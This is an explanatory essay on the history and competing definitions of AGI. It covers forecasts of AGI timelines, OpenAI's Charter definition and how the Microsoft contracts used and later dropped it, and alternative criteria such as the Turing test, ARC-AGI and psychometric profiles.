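The second of these is a fairly careful work-based definition. It fixes a date, so automation cannot change the target by making work cheaper. It also allows counting either jobs or wages. In the hypothetical economy described earlier, an AI system that could do 45% of the jobs but 73% of the work by pay would qualify through wages.

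Karnofsky's short definition requires a transition, whereas his detailed definition, which is about jobs, requires only the ability to do the work. He acknowledged that neither strictly implies the other, but thought that a system meeting the detailed definition would very probably meet the short one. He used "unaided" to distinguish these systems from the AI of 2016, not because he expected AI to work alone. He wrote that human scientists might make faster progress with such systems than the systems would make by themselves.

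People found it hard to picture a change on this scale. Open Philanthropy later reported that most people who saw the short definition of transformative AI misunderstood it, probably because consultants and others were using "fourth industrial revolution" for something much smaller. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, compared four definitions of transformative AI and found all of them somewhat ambiguous. They suggested distinguishing three levels of change, because a technology can transform one important area, as nuclear weapons transformed war, or spread through the whole economy, as electricity did, without changing human life as much as the industrial revolution did.

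In the 2018 survey described above, Gruetzemacher and colleagues defined transformative AI more precisely, as AI that transforms society "by replacing humans" in at least half of economically useful work. This definition is easier to turn into survey questions, but it leaves out some of what Karnofsky wanted to include. For example, it excludes an AI system that makes human scientists ten times as productive, even though such a system could well start a new industrial revolution.

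Karnofsky put little weight on surveys. He thought that respondents mostly gave off-the-cuff answers without breaking the problem into parts, and that they might overlook how fast the field was growing. His colleague Ajeya Cotra instead used a model called "biological anchors". It estimates how much computation it would take to train a transformative system, using quantities such as the brain's computing power as a guide, and then estimates when developers could afford that much. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* gives the model's median as 2052, and lists later personal estimates of 2060 from Karnofsky in 2021 and 2040 from Cotra in 2022. Other models of when human-level or transformative AI would arrive had medians from 2064 to beyond the year 3000. Even with a reasonably clear milestone, forecasters could still disagree widely about when AI would reach it.

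### Forecasts in 2026

Forecasts since then have mostly moved earlier. On Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions, the median for AGI fell from 2039 in 2023 to 2031 in 2025. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Metaculus settled its questions using sets of capability thresholds, some involving robots, rather than by counting jobs. These thresholds are easier to check than "most economically valuable work", but a system might pass them and still be unable to hold down a job.

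Many recent questions cover only work that people can do remotely, at a computer. This restriction removes the uncertainty about robots that may have confused respondents in the AI Impacts surveys, and it makes the milestone easier to reach.

The newest median forecasts for a work-based definition of AGI come from a panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers their answers from April and May 2026. The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do so on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks, judged by the standards of 2025, and cost no more than five times as much as equivalent human labour.

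The median expert gave an 80% chance that such a system would exist before 2100 and, if it did, expected it in 2050. The superforecasters' median year was 2047. Both dates assume that AGI arrives this century. If we include the 20% chance that it doesn't, the experts' figures imply only about a 40% chance by 2050 and an even chance sometime between 2050 and 2065. These estimates are approximate because they combine medians from different questions.

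The question also had an unusual rule that AGI would count as having arrived only once more than half of the panel agreed that it had. This guarantees that the question has an answer, since the institute can poll its members. But panelists had to forecast one another's opinions as well as AI, and if the panel was slow to recognise AGI, the correct answer would be a later date.

These dates may be too late. The same panel forecast how long a software task AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The experts' median was 3.4 hours. On May 8, before the survey had closed, the evaluation group METR reported that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3.1 hours. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters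 and the public had underestimated it the most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less. Those who overestimated it were mostly leaders of AI companies, and they did so only slightly.

However, a good record over a year or two may not carry over to longer forecasts. In a survey that asked people to predict AI progress in 2025, Epoch AI found that those who expected HLMI by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later. People can agree on how fast test scores will rise and still disagree about how far AI is from being able to do everyone's job.

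Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) also tried to measure the trend in work directly in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*. They had experienced workers make over 60,000 judgements of AI's attempts at more than 6,000 text-based tasks from O\*NET. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, models succeeded roughly 60% of the time in the second quarter of 2024 and more than 70% by the third quarter of 2025. If the trend continues, they will succeed at most text-based tasks 88% to 97% of the time by 2030. This forecast could come true 20 years before the panel's AGI without contradicting the panel's forecast, because it concerns separate tasks and only "minimally sufficient" work, a much lower standard than outperforming people.

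#### Asking what an employer would prefer

The earliest of these dates concern AI research itself. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, defines its milestones by what an AI company would choose. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) describes an "Automated Coder" as an AI for which the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. A later milestone, the "Superhuman AI Researcher", arrives when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI.

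In August 2026, the member of the group who expected the fastest progress gave the second milestone a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. By November, all of the group's forecasters thought it would probably arrive in 2027, unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*). They changed their minds after METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration.

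An employer's preference is an attractive test because it combines quality, speed and cost, and nobody has to list the tasks in the job. But these two milestones compare people without AI to AI without people. A company can have both, so it might reach the second milestone and still find that its researchers and AI systems do better together.

### Feasibility and adoption

Most of these forecasts concern what machines could do. Critics may object that this leaves out much of what people want to know. A worker who reads that AI will be able to do her job by 2047 still doesn't know whether she will lose it, because a capable machine might be too expensive, the law might require a human, or customers might prefer one.

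Cost is the least hidden of these. Machines must be cheaper than people to count as HLMI, and Karnofsky required them to cost roughly the same. The Forecasting Research Institute's much looser limit would allow a system that charged $250 for work an analyst does for $50, although hardly any employer would buy it. The questions don't mention regulation or demand, and AI Impacts told respondents to disregard some reasons people might want a human.

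Forecasters leave out employment law and customer demand partly because they are asking AI researchers, who have no special knowledge of either. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* acknowledges that researchers may lack this expertise. If they forecast adoption directly, nobody could tell whether a late date reflected doubts about the technology or a guess about regulators. It makes more sense to ask AI researchers about capability and then ask economists what would follow from it.

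In March 2026, Karger and colleagues asked economists to forecast the US economy under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress. InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it* reports their forecasts for the share of adults working or looking for work in 2050. The share was 62.6% in 2025, and the economists expected it to fall to 59.2% with slow progress. Their median for rapid progress was 55.0%, so they expect most adults to remain in the labour force even if AI advances quickly. They were very unsure of this, with a range from 45.5% to 61.0% in the rapid case.

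Other people connect capability and job losses more closely. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) surveyed US adults and Anthropic staff. More than half of the staff thought AI could do 80% or more of their current work by 2030, but only 5% of US workers thought so about their own jobs. People who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and this link was about equally strong in both groups.

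AI Impacts defends its surveys more modestly, arguing that governments deciding whether to regulate a technology already rely on guesses about the future, so they may as well hear the guesses of people who know the field. It recommends treating the forecast dates as rough estimates.

Leaving adoption out is reasonable, but it makes forecasts harder to check, because nobody has tried to build most of the machines they describe. For individual tasks, AI Impacts counts a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could build AI that does it within a year if it chose to. If no laboratory chooses to, it may never be clear whether the forecast was right. The Forecasting Research Institute handles this by polling its panel, and the AI Futures Project does so by imagining an employer's decision, but both methods still require someone to judge what AI could do without having seen it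 do the whole job.

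## How did OpenAI adopt the definition, and what did its contracts make of it?

Forecasters had defined their milestones by work for several years before OpenAI did. Between OpenAI's opening in December 2015 and the publication of its Charter in April 2018, its founders described what they wanted to build in quite different terms.

### Before the Charter

Some later accounts overlook this, including the Daily Star's *OpenAI's AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract*, which attributes the Charter's definition to Sam Altman, Ilya Sutskever, Elon Musk and the other founders in 2015. But in an email to Musk that June, Altman proposed a lab that would create the first general AI and use it for "individual empowerment". Musk agreed with all five points of the plan. Individual empowerment sounds closer to augmenting people's labour than to replacing it, although Altman's pitch was short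 and did not explain the phrase.

In its public announcement that December, OpenAI said its goal was to advance "digital intelligence" in the way most likely to benefit humanity, without needing to make a financial return. It repeated this goal in its tax filings. American nonprofits must describe their mission or main activities to the tax authority every year, and the authority can use the description to judge whether they still deserve their tax exemption. Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, compared OpenAI's descriptions from 2016 to 2024. OpenAI replaced "digital intelligence" with "general-purpose artificial intelligence" in its 2021 filing. AGI appeared by name only in 2024, in a single sentence that did not define it.

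The older goal of advancing digital intelligence had no endpoint, so a lab could make a little progress every year without ever having to decide whether it had succeeded.

In private, the founders wrote about AGI mostly as a technical problem. OpenAI (2024) published many of their emails during its legal dispute with Musk. In February 2016 Sutskever told Musk that "full human level AI" would require progress on learning without labelled examples, transferring knowledge between tasks and learning over a lifetime. In July 2017 he wrote that researchers still did not know how to make a system use its understanding of one thing to learn another, make it curious, train it to find underlying causes as a scientist does, or make it adapt to unfamiliar situations. These are all mental abilities that a researcher could test for without referring to jobs.

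They also thought of AGI as a source of power. In September 2017 Sutskever and Greg Brockman, another founder, wrote to Musk that OpenAI's goal was to make the future good and avoid an AGI dictatorship. They objected that the company structure he wanted could let him become a dictator. A machine that made a dictatorship possible would presumably be very good at valuable work, but they didn't describe it that way.

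The Charter named AGI as the goal and defined it by economically valuable work. OpenAI also promises in it that if a safety-conscious project whose values it shares comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with that project and start helping it. The typical trigger is "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". To keep that promise, OpenAI's leaders would need to judge how close a rival was to success. The definition gives them a standard, but two people could apply it to the same rival and disagree about whether it was two years or ten from outperforming humans at "most" such work.

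OpenAI did not use the definition consistently afterwards. In July 2019, AIwire (2019) quoted it describing AGI as a system that could learn a subject as well as the world's leading experts, and learn more subjects than any single person, like a tool with the combined skills of Curie, Turing and Bach. Because that description is about learning, it fits Nilsson's educable systems better than it fits the Charter. In a 2023 post, Altman described AGI as AI systems "generally smarter than humans". In a court filing, OpenAI (2025) described its mission since 2015 as ensuring that AI "with the ability to outperform humans" benefits everyone. This wording keeps the Charter's verb but leaves out work, and it applies a later phrase to the mission OpenAI had at its founding.

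### Why OpenAI chose these words

The Charter names no author. OpenAI says it came from two years of refining its strategy, with feedback from many people inside and outside the organisation. No known published email or testimony establishes who suggested the definition or why, so any explanation has to rest on circumstances, some of which are much better documented than others.

The best-documented possible reason for the definition is OpenAI's need for money. In July 2017 OpenAI had 55 staff and 600 GPUs, the chips used to train AI. Sutskever wanted 5,000 GPUs as soon as possible, and thought AGI could ultimately take somewhat less than $10 billion of hardware. Brockman proposed making OpenAI partly a for-profit company from 2018. By March 2018, the month before the Charter came out, Microsoft's executives had heard about plans for a commercial arm, according to GeekWire, a technology news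 site that reviewed more than 200 documents from Musk's lawsuit. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, wondered whether OpenAI's big donors knew. In the Charter itself, OpenAI anticipates "needing to marshal substantial resources". Investors could at least see how they might earn a return from a goal stated as economic value.

But nobody has produced an email in which a founder makes that connection, and other parts of the Charter would worry an investor. In it, OpenAI says its primary duty is to humanity and promises to help a competitor in some circumstances. The definition also doesn't seem to have won over Microsoft, the investor that mattered most. Scott's stated reason for investing in 2019 was that he "got very, very worried" about how far ahead Google was in training models. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified that he and Scott found OpenAI's work on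 large language models more promising than other approaches. Neither reason depends on what OpenAI meant by AGI.

Forecasters may also have influenced the definition. Holden Karnofsky, whose 2016 definition of transformative AI was partly based on work, joined OpenAI's board in 2017, when Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI a $30 million grant. He was therefore well placed to comment on a draft. There is no public evidence that he suggested the wording, and OpenAI's definition lacks the fixed date and rough limit on cost in his own.

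The evidence for measurability is weaker than one might expect. Jack Clark, OpenAI's strategy and communications director, presented the new Charter to a committee of the US Congress on 18 April in *Written Testimony of Jack Clark* (Clark, 2018). He also helped produce the AI Index, which tracks progress in AI, and he devoted a third of his recommendations to measurement. He complained that developers of self-driving cars kept their performance figures secret, that robotics had no standard test environments and that governments knew little about where people were using AI. He also wanted the government to measure AI's effect on the economy and the workforce, since published estimates of how many jobs it would destroy by 2030 ranged from 400 million to 800 million.

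In the month OpenAI published its definition based on work, its leadership included Clark, who cared a great deal about measuring AI and about its effect on jobs. But he treated these as problems for government, and in his recommendations he did not propose using the definition to measure anything. If OpenAI had wanted a measurable goal, it could have chosen a list of occupations or a percentage, as forecasters had already done.

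OpenAI may also have chosen a definition based on work to avoid arguments about whether machines can be conscious or really understand. The Charter's wording does avoid those arguments, but that doesn't show that OpenAI chose it for this reason. In the 2016 and 2017 emails about research, the founders argued about hardware, missing ideas and beating game players, and they don't seem to have been debating consciousness.

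A simpler explanation for the word "outperform" may be that OpenAI described its final goal in the same terms it used to measure its progress. In 2017 it judged much of that progress by whether its systems could beat people at the video game Dota 2. Sutskever reported in his July email that its program had beaten its best human tester, a player ranked in the top 30 in North America who could beat the top player about 30% of the time.

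Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientist, told colleagues that he had pitched Brockman a collaboration on "extending human intellect with AI — versus beating humans". GeekWire reports that the call was friendly but that Horvitz did not sense much interest. He suspected that OpenAI was working on Dota to show that AI could "crush humans", and that Musk wanted to demonstrate why people should worry about AI. This is only Horvitz's account of a single call, but it shows that he put the choice between assisting people and outperforming them directly to one of OpenAI's founders around the beginning of 2018, a few months before the Charter.

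### What the contracts did with the definition

The definition soon had legal consequences. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019, and for almost seven years part of what it bought depended on whether AGI had been achieved. The companies changed the terms several times.

| Agreement | Who decided that AGI had arrived | What followed for Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | OpenAI's nonprofit board | Its commercial rights did not cover AGI |
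| 2023 ("sufficient AGI") | OpenAI, with Microsoft's agreement | Its rights ended only once OpenAI's systems could earn about $100 billion in profit |
| October 2025 | OpenAI, if an independent panel agreed | It lost its exclusivity and its rights to research methods, but kept models and products until 2032 |
| February 2026 | No change | No change |
| April 2026 | Nobody | Nothing |

#### 2019: the Charter's words in a contract

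OpenAI said it made the first deal because it needed capital. It said building a product would have changed its focus, so it would instead license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. In the same announcement, it said it hoped AGI would give everyone the "economic freedom to pursue what they find most fulfilling", much as Nilsson had hoped in 1984.

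The contract stayed private until 2026, when it became an exhibit in the trial of Musk's lawsuit. The Verge reporter Hayden Field described it in *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026). The 36-page agreement gives "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work" as the meaning of AGI.

This is the Charter's definition, except that the contract has "a system" instead of "systems". On a strict reading, a thousand narrow programs that each did one job could together meet the Charter's definition, just as they could pass Nilsson's employment test, but none of them alone would meet the contract's. The lawyers may not have intended this difference, and many contracts have a standard clause under which the singular includes the plural.

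OpenAI used to say on its website that its nonprofit board would determine when it had reached AGI, and that its licences to Microsoft covered only technology developed before then. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had supplied 85% of the limited partners' money, which let it block any major change to the company's structure. But it could not stop the board from deciding that OpenAI's most valuable technology was AGI and therefore not covered by the licences.

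The arrangement made sense for a nonprofit that did not want one company to own AGI, but it relied on a phrase that reasonable people can read in very different ways. It also gave both sides a financial interest in how they read the phrase, since OpenAI would gain from a low bar for AGI and Microsoft from a high one. Willison also argues, in his history of the clause, that an agreement that depends on knowing when AGI has arrived needs something more concrete than the Charter.

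#### 2023: a profit threshold

OpenAI and Microsoft agreed on a more concrete standard in 2023, when Microsoft invested another $10 billion. The Information, a technology news outlet, made it public in December 2024. According to the passage Willison reproduces, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had systems with "the ability to generate the maximum total profits" owed to its earliest investors, including Microsoft. Documents that OpenAI gave investors put those profits at about $100 billion. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes this as an addition to the work-based definition, which the agreement kept. Wired later reported that the contract called the new standard "sufficient AGI" and that Microsoft had to agree before OpenAI could say it had met the standard.

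The $100 billion figure seems to come from the limits OpenAI had set on its investors' returns. It was not an estimate of what most human work is worth. *Musk v Altman 4:24-cv-04722*, a digest of the court filings, lists the most Microsoft could receive: $20 billion for the $1 billion it invested in 2019, $12 billion for $2 billion in 2021, and $60 billion for $10 billion in 2023. These add up to $92 billion, which leaves about $8 billion for the other early investors. In effect, Microsoft would keep its rights until OpenAI could pay all these investors their maximum returns.

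These limits were generous. Amy Hood, Microsoft's finance chief, said in 2019 that the cap was "larger than 90% of public companies". The threshold was also far beyond anything OpenAI had earned. In 2022, the goal people inside OpenAI mentioned most was $100 million in revenue, a thousandth of the profit its systems would have to be able to earn. When the threshold became public, OpenAI was losing money and did not expect an annual profit until 2029.

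The AGI threshold might also have risen over time. Microsoft's $60 billion limit was due to grow by 20% a year from January 2025, which would have brought it to about $149 billion after five increases. If the threshold rose with what investors were owed, a system that qualified one year might not have qualified the next, even if its abilities hadn't changed.

Profit is a poor substitute for work as a test of AGI. Google's parent company made a profit of about $100 billion in 2024, mostly by selling advertising, and nobody took this as a sign of AGI. A profit test could also miss AGI, because if several companies had systems that could do most human work, competition might push prices so low that none of them earned much. Similarly, in the invented economy in the first section, the machines' share of spending fell when they made the work cheap.

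Even so, Microsoft had good reason to want this condition, because it was protecting an investment, and a profit figure made it hard for OpenAI to end the contract by adopting a convenient reading of "most". But the condition was not easy to check. It required the *ability* to generate the profits, so OpenAI could in principle have met it before earning them, and somebody would then have had to decide whether a forecast of future profits was believable.

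#### October 2025: an outside panel

When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it and Microsoft revised their agreement again. Under the new terms, OpenAI could still declare AGI, but an independent expert panel would have to verify the declaration. The decision was no longer left to companies with money at stake. However, their announcement did not explain what standard the panel would apply.

The companies also made the decision less important. Microsoft now had rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including models built after AGI. It would keep its rights to OpenAI's research, meaning the confidential methods behind the models, until the panel verified AGI or 2030, whichever came first. Verification would also have ended Microsoft's exclusive right to sell access to OpenAI's models through its cloud service, and OpenAI would have stopped sharing revenue with Microsoft.

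These were still valuable, but Microsoft would no longer have lost the technology itself. Under the 2019 terms, Microsoft's rights ended at AGI. By late 2025, AGI was one of several events that could change the companies' commercial relationship. GeekWire reported that Microsoft held 27% of OpenAI and that OpenAI had promised to spend $250 billion on Microsoft's cloud.

#### 2026: the end of the clause

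On 27 February 2026, OpenAI announced new funding and new partners. In a joint statement with Microsoft the same day, OpenAI said that nothing in the announcements changed the October terms. The companies specifically stated that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had achieved it remained the same.

These terms remained the same for two months. On 27 April the companies announced an amendment that made Microsoft's licence non-exclusive but kept it running to 2032. Microsoft would stop paying OpenAI a share of its revenue. OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a share of its own revenue until 2030, at the same percentage and up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress".

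Willison took these words to mean that the companies had dropped the AGI clause, and *Microsoft and OpenAI's famed AGI agreement is dead* reported the same. After that, no payment or licence depended on whether AGI had arrived, so neither a board nor a panel had to decide. The trial of Musk's lawsuit began the same day, so the public saw the 2019 contract's definition only after the contract had stopped depending on it.

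Neither company seems to have explained why it gave up the clause. The simplest explanation is that fixed dates are easier to plan around. A company that has committed hundreds of billions of dollars to computing will want to know what it will owe its partner in 2029, and it cannot know if that depends on a panel's opinion of a future AI model.

OpenAI also published new principles in April 2026, which mention AGI far less than the Charter does. The Charter uses the term a dozen times in about a page. The change fits with the contract amendment, which made AGI less central to what OpenAI owed Microsoft. Journalists still kept quoting the Charter's definition as OpenAI's own.

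### "Welcome to the AGI era"

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and Brockman, now its president, ended a briefing for reporters with the words "Welcome to the AGI era." Some outlets treated this as an announcement that AGI existed. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, reported that Brockman had told journalists the model qualified as AGI. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, attributed the claim to the company, reporting that OpenAI believed Astra "likely marks the onset" of AGI as the Charter defines it.

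Brockman himself was more guarded. When asked whether Astra could mark the arrival of AGI, he said, "I think it might be about this model," according to Fried. Constantin, citing the Washington Post, quotes him as saying "I think we're there" but leaving readers to decide whether Astra qualified for them. Siegler reproduces a report from The New Stack in which Brockman called it "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era".

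The New Stack also reports that a journalist asked Brockman whether this was an official declaration. He did not say yes, but replied that the term no longer had a contractual trigger attached to it, and called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept". So he was giving a personal opinion, and in his view there was no longer anything to declare formally. He repeated the broader claim later that month, telling the investment firm a16z that humanity had entered the age of AGI, according to IT之家's *OpenAI联合创始人布罗克曼：人类已迈入通用人工智能时代* (2026), a Chinese news report.

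It isn't clear which definition he had in mind. Franzen used the Charter's definition, while Constantin wrote that OpenAI defines AGI as systems that are generally smarter than humans, which is the wording in Altman's 2023 post. A person could accept one definition and reject the other, since a system could be smarter than people and still be unable to do physical work.

The results that OpenAI released with Astra do not show whether it meets the Charter's definition of AGI. Franzen reports a score of 97.6% on a set of very hard mathematics problems and 72.6% on part of OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a model can carry out tasks on a computer. The second test is closer to office work, and Astra took about 40 minutes per task, compared with about 75 for OpenAI's previous model. Neither score measures the share of economically valuable work at which Astra outperforms people.

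Mia Glaese, who leads research at OpenAI, also said she expected users to delegate much more complex work, "with humans directing the work at a much higher level". Directing the work could mean correcting the model every ten minutes, or setting a goal on Monday and collecting the result on Friday. Whether such a system is "highly autonomous" depends on how much direction it still needs.

Siegler concluded that AGI had become a marketing term, so OpenAI had nothing to lose by using it. He is right that the claim had become much easier to make. If OpenAI had formally declared AGI in March 2026, the expert panel would have had to examine the claim, and Microsoft could have lost its exclusive rights. By the time Brockman spoke, OpenAI could call a model AGI without having to prove it to anyone. There is no evidence that he was waiting for the clause to end, and Astra did not come out until September.

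## What other criteria were available, and why did the work-based one spread?

When Brockman suggested that GPT-6 Astra might be AGI, his listeners could have checked the idea against several definitions besides OpenAI's. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) sorts such definitions by whether a system must already be able to do things or must be able to learn them, and by which things count, from anything at all down to the important things that people can do. OpenAI's definition requires existing ability over the narrowest range, since it covers only human work that has economic value.

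### Passing for a person

In Alan Turing's imitation game, an interrogator exchanges text messages with a hidden man and a hidden woman, and the man tries to pass for the woman. Turing proposed putting a machine in the man's place. Researchers now usually ask the interrogator to tell a machine from a person, and the machine succeeds if interrogators can't reliably do so.

Language models can now pass the Turing test. *Who are you?* (2026) describes experiments by Jones and Bergen in which GPT-4.5 played a persona and interrogators judged it human in 73% of games. The older GPT-4, with its best prompt, had reached 49.7%, compared with 66% for real people. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports a similar result in Finnish, which the researchers had expected to be harder for a model. In 36 games, judges were right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided three times.

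Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, noted that models had passed the Turing test "without any fanfare" (Suleyman, 2025, *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*). One reason may be that people had valued the test mainly as a proxy for other abilities, and it proved a poor one. According to Todd's *Do we already have AGI?*, the best models in April 2026 were still worse than almost all humans at managing anything that took more than a couple of days, such as getting a contractor to decorate a bathroom.

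### Reward in every computable environment

Shane Legg, who had suggested the name AGI, and Marcus Hutter proposed a much more abstract criterion in 2007. They defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and wrote this as a formula:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

Here π is the agent and Υ(π) is its intelligence. E is the set of all environments that a computer program could produce, and μ is one of them. V, which is at most 1, is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that produces the environment, so each extra bit halves the environment's weight.

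If one environment takes 5 bits to describe and another takes 15, the simpler one has a weight of 1/32 and the other 1/32,768, so a perfect result in the simpler one adds 1,024 times as much to the score. An accounts office, with its clients, colleagues and tax law, would take an enormously long program to describe, so running its payroll perfectly would add practically nothing. An agent gets a high score by doing well in many simple environments, most of which don't resemble paid work.

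Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no general method exists for finding the shortest program that produces a given environment. Legg and Hutter themselves acknowledged "various practical challenges" to turning their definition into a test. Goldfeder and colleagues, who point this out, also call the definition infeasible, because no system with finite resources could do well in every computable environment. The formula only ranks agents and doesn't set a minimum score for AGI, so this limit is less serious than it would be if AGI required a nearly perfect score. But without a minimum score, the formula can't be used to determine whether AGI has arrived.

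### Learning new skills efficiently

François Chollet objects to judging machines by their skills because developers can train a machine to be skilled at a task if they have enough data. Two people might play chess equally well, one after 50 games and the other after 50,000, and most of us would think the first had shown more intelligence. In 2019 Chollet defined intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency" over a range of tasks, taking into account what a system knew at the start, how much experience it had, and how far the new tasks differed from that experience.

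The ARC Prize Foundation runs tests that grew out of this idea. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation defines AGI as a system that can learn whatever people can, just as efficiently. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small, turn-based games without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the rules, guess the goal and then reach it. About 500 members of the public played the games first. The foundation set the human standard for each level at the median number of actions taken by the players who finished it.

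Astra beat that standard on 96% of levels, and on average used about half as many actions. The foundation had expected people to keep their lead in efficiency for longer. But Astra's score depended on its harness, the software that connects a model to a test. With a standard harness that carried forward only the notes Astra wrote, it scored 62.7% and the run cost about $26,000. With one that also preserved its hidden reasoning between requests, it scored 99.9% and the run cost about $19,000. Human players cost about $13 for each game they attempted, so using fewer actions doesn't necessarily mean spending less money.

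ARC Prize still does not call Astra an AGI, and said in advance that a perfect score on its games would not prove AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of what people learn to do. The foundation's definition also covers learning to nurse or to run a business, and no set of puzzles can sample all of that.

### Depth and breadth of performance

Morris and colleagues rate systems on how well they perform and how wide a range of tasks they can do. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue was excellent at one task, while a chatbot that does thousands of tasks passably is general but weak. The scale for general systems runs from "Emerging" through "Competent" to superhuman levels. Aguilera Briones notes that Morris and colleagues placed the leading language models at "Emerging" and thought "Competent" was closest to what most people had meant by AGI.

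This allows for gradual progress, but *Pathways to AGI* objects that the levels do not settle which tasks should count or how to sample them. Google DeepMind's next attempt, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), starts from mental abilities instead. It lists ten: perception, generation (producing speech, movement and other output), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and controlling one's own thinking), executive functions (such as planning), problem solving and social cognition.

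Evaluators would test a system and a large, representative sample of adults who had finished secondary school on the same tasks under the same conditions, then calculate the percentage of people the system beats on each ability. Morris and colleagues had compared systems with adults who already had the relevant skill, so the newer standard is easier to meet on specialist tasks.

Burnell and colleagues have published profiles of three hypothetical systems but none of a real one. They think existing tests leave large gaps in the coverage of learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition. They do not offer their framework as a replacement for tests of real work, and they cite GDPval as an example of an evaluation that can help predict economic effects.

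Legg, a coauthor of both Google DeepMind papers, wrote with Hutter in 2007 that human intelligence was "far too limited" to serve as the standard. By 2026 he was helping to measure machines by how many school-leavers they could outperform, presumably because a team of researchers could carry out that measurement.

### A psychometric profile

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) adapts tests that psychologists use to divide human intelligence into separate abilities. It defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Ten abilities are worth ten points each, and an AI must score 100 to count as AGI.

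| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

The total can mislead, as Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge. A system with full marks for everything except storing memories would score 90 but would forget each day's work by the next. They recommend publishing the whole profile of scores. The total also depends on the choice of equal weights, and two graders could reach different totals because people have to grade many of the tasks by hand.

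Comparing AI with one adult avoids a difficulty in Nilsson's employment test, which required the abilities of a whole workforce. Hendrycks and colleagues call their target "human-level AI, not economy-level AI". They use "Replacement AI" for a system that does almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people. They think either could arrive first. On this view, what OpenAI defines is important but shouldn't be called AGI.

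The two approaches also treat workarounds differently. A model that cannot store memories can reread a long record of earlier conversations each time. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a "contortion" that hides a weakness. An employer might not care how the system remembers a client's instructions, as long as it follows them at an acceptable price.

### The case for giving up generality

Goldfeder and colleagues, who include the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, think the search for human-like generality is a mistake. They argue that people seem general to themselves because they cannot see what they are unable to do. Magnus Carlsen is perhaps the best human chess player ever, but it isn't hard to write a program that beats him. Evolution made people good at what they needed to survive, and they can adapt quickly within that range.

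Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk have replied that the brain is general in the sense that a computer is, because with enough time, memory and data it could learn anything computable. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that nobody has unlimited time or memory, and that under real limits people can handle only a tiny share of all possible problems. Both sides could be right. Their disagreement affects what we should call human intelligence more than whether a machine could match it.

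They also argue that specialised systems will win, partly because of the "no free lunch" theorem. This theorem shows that no learning algorithm does better than any other when averaged over every possible problem, so success on some problems depends on assumptions that fit them. But most possible problems have no pattern to learn, whereas human jobs have much in common, such as language, physical objects and other people. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out one system that is good at all of them, though a specialised system might still be cheaper for each.

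Their alternative is "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which can learn to exceed humans at anything important that people can do and can also do tasks that people cannot. This is close to Nilsson's wish for systems that could learn any job. They would measure it by how fast a system learns a new task, which would reward learning, something OpenAI's definition does not mention. However, "important" is at least as vague as "economically valuable", and someone would still have to choose which new tasks to test.

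### How other laboratories describe the goal

Google DeepMind describes AGI as AI that is "at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks". This criterion depends on whether a task is cognitive, not on what it pays, so it includes solving a crossword and excludes laying bricks.

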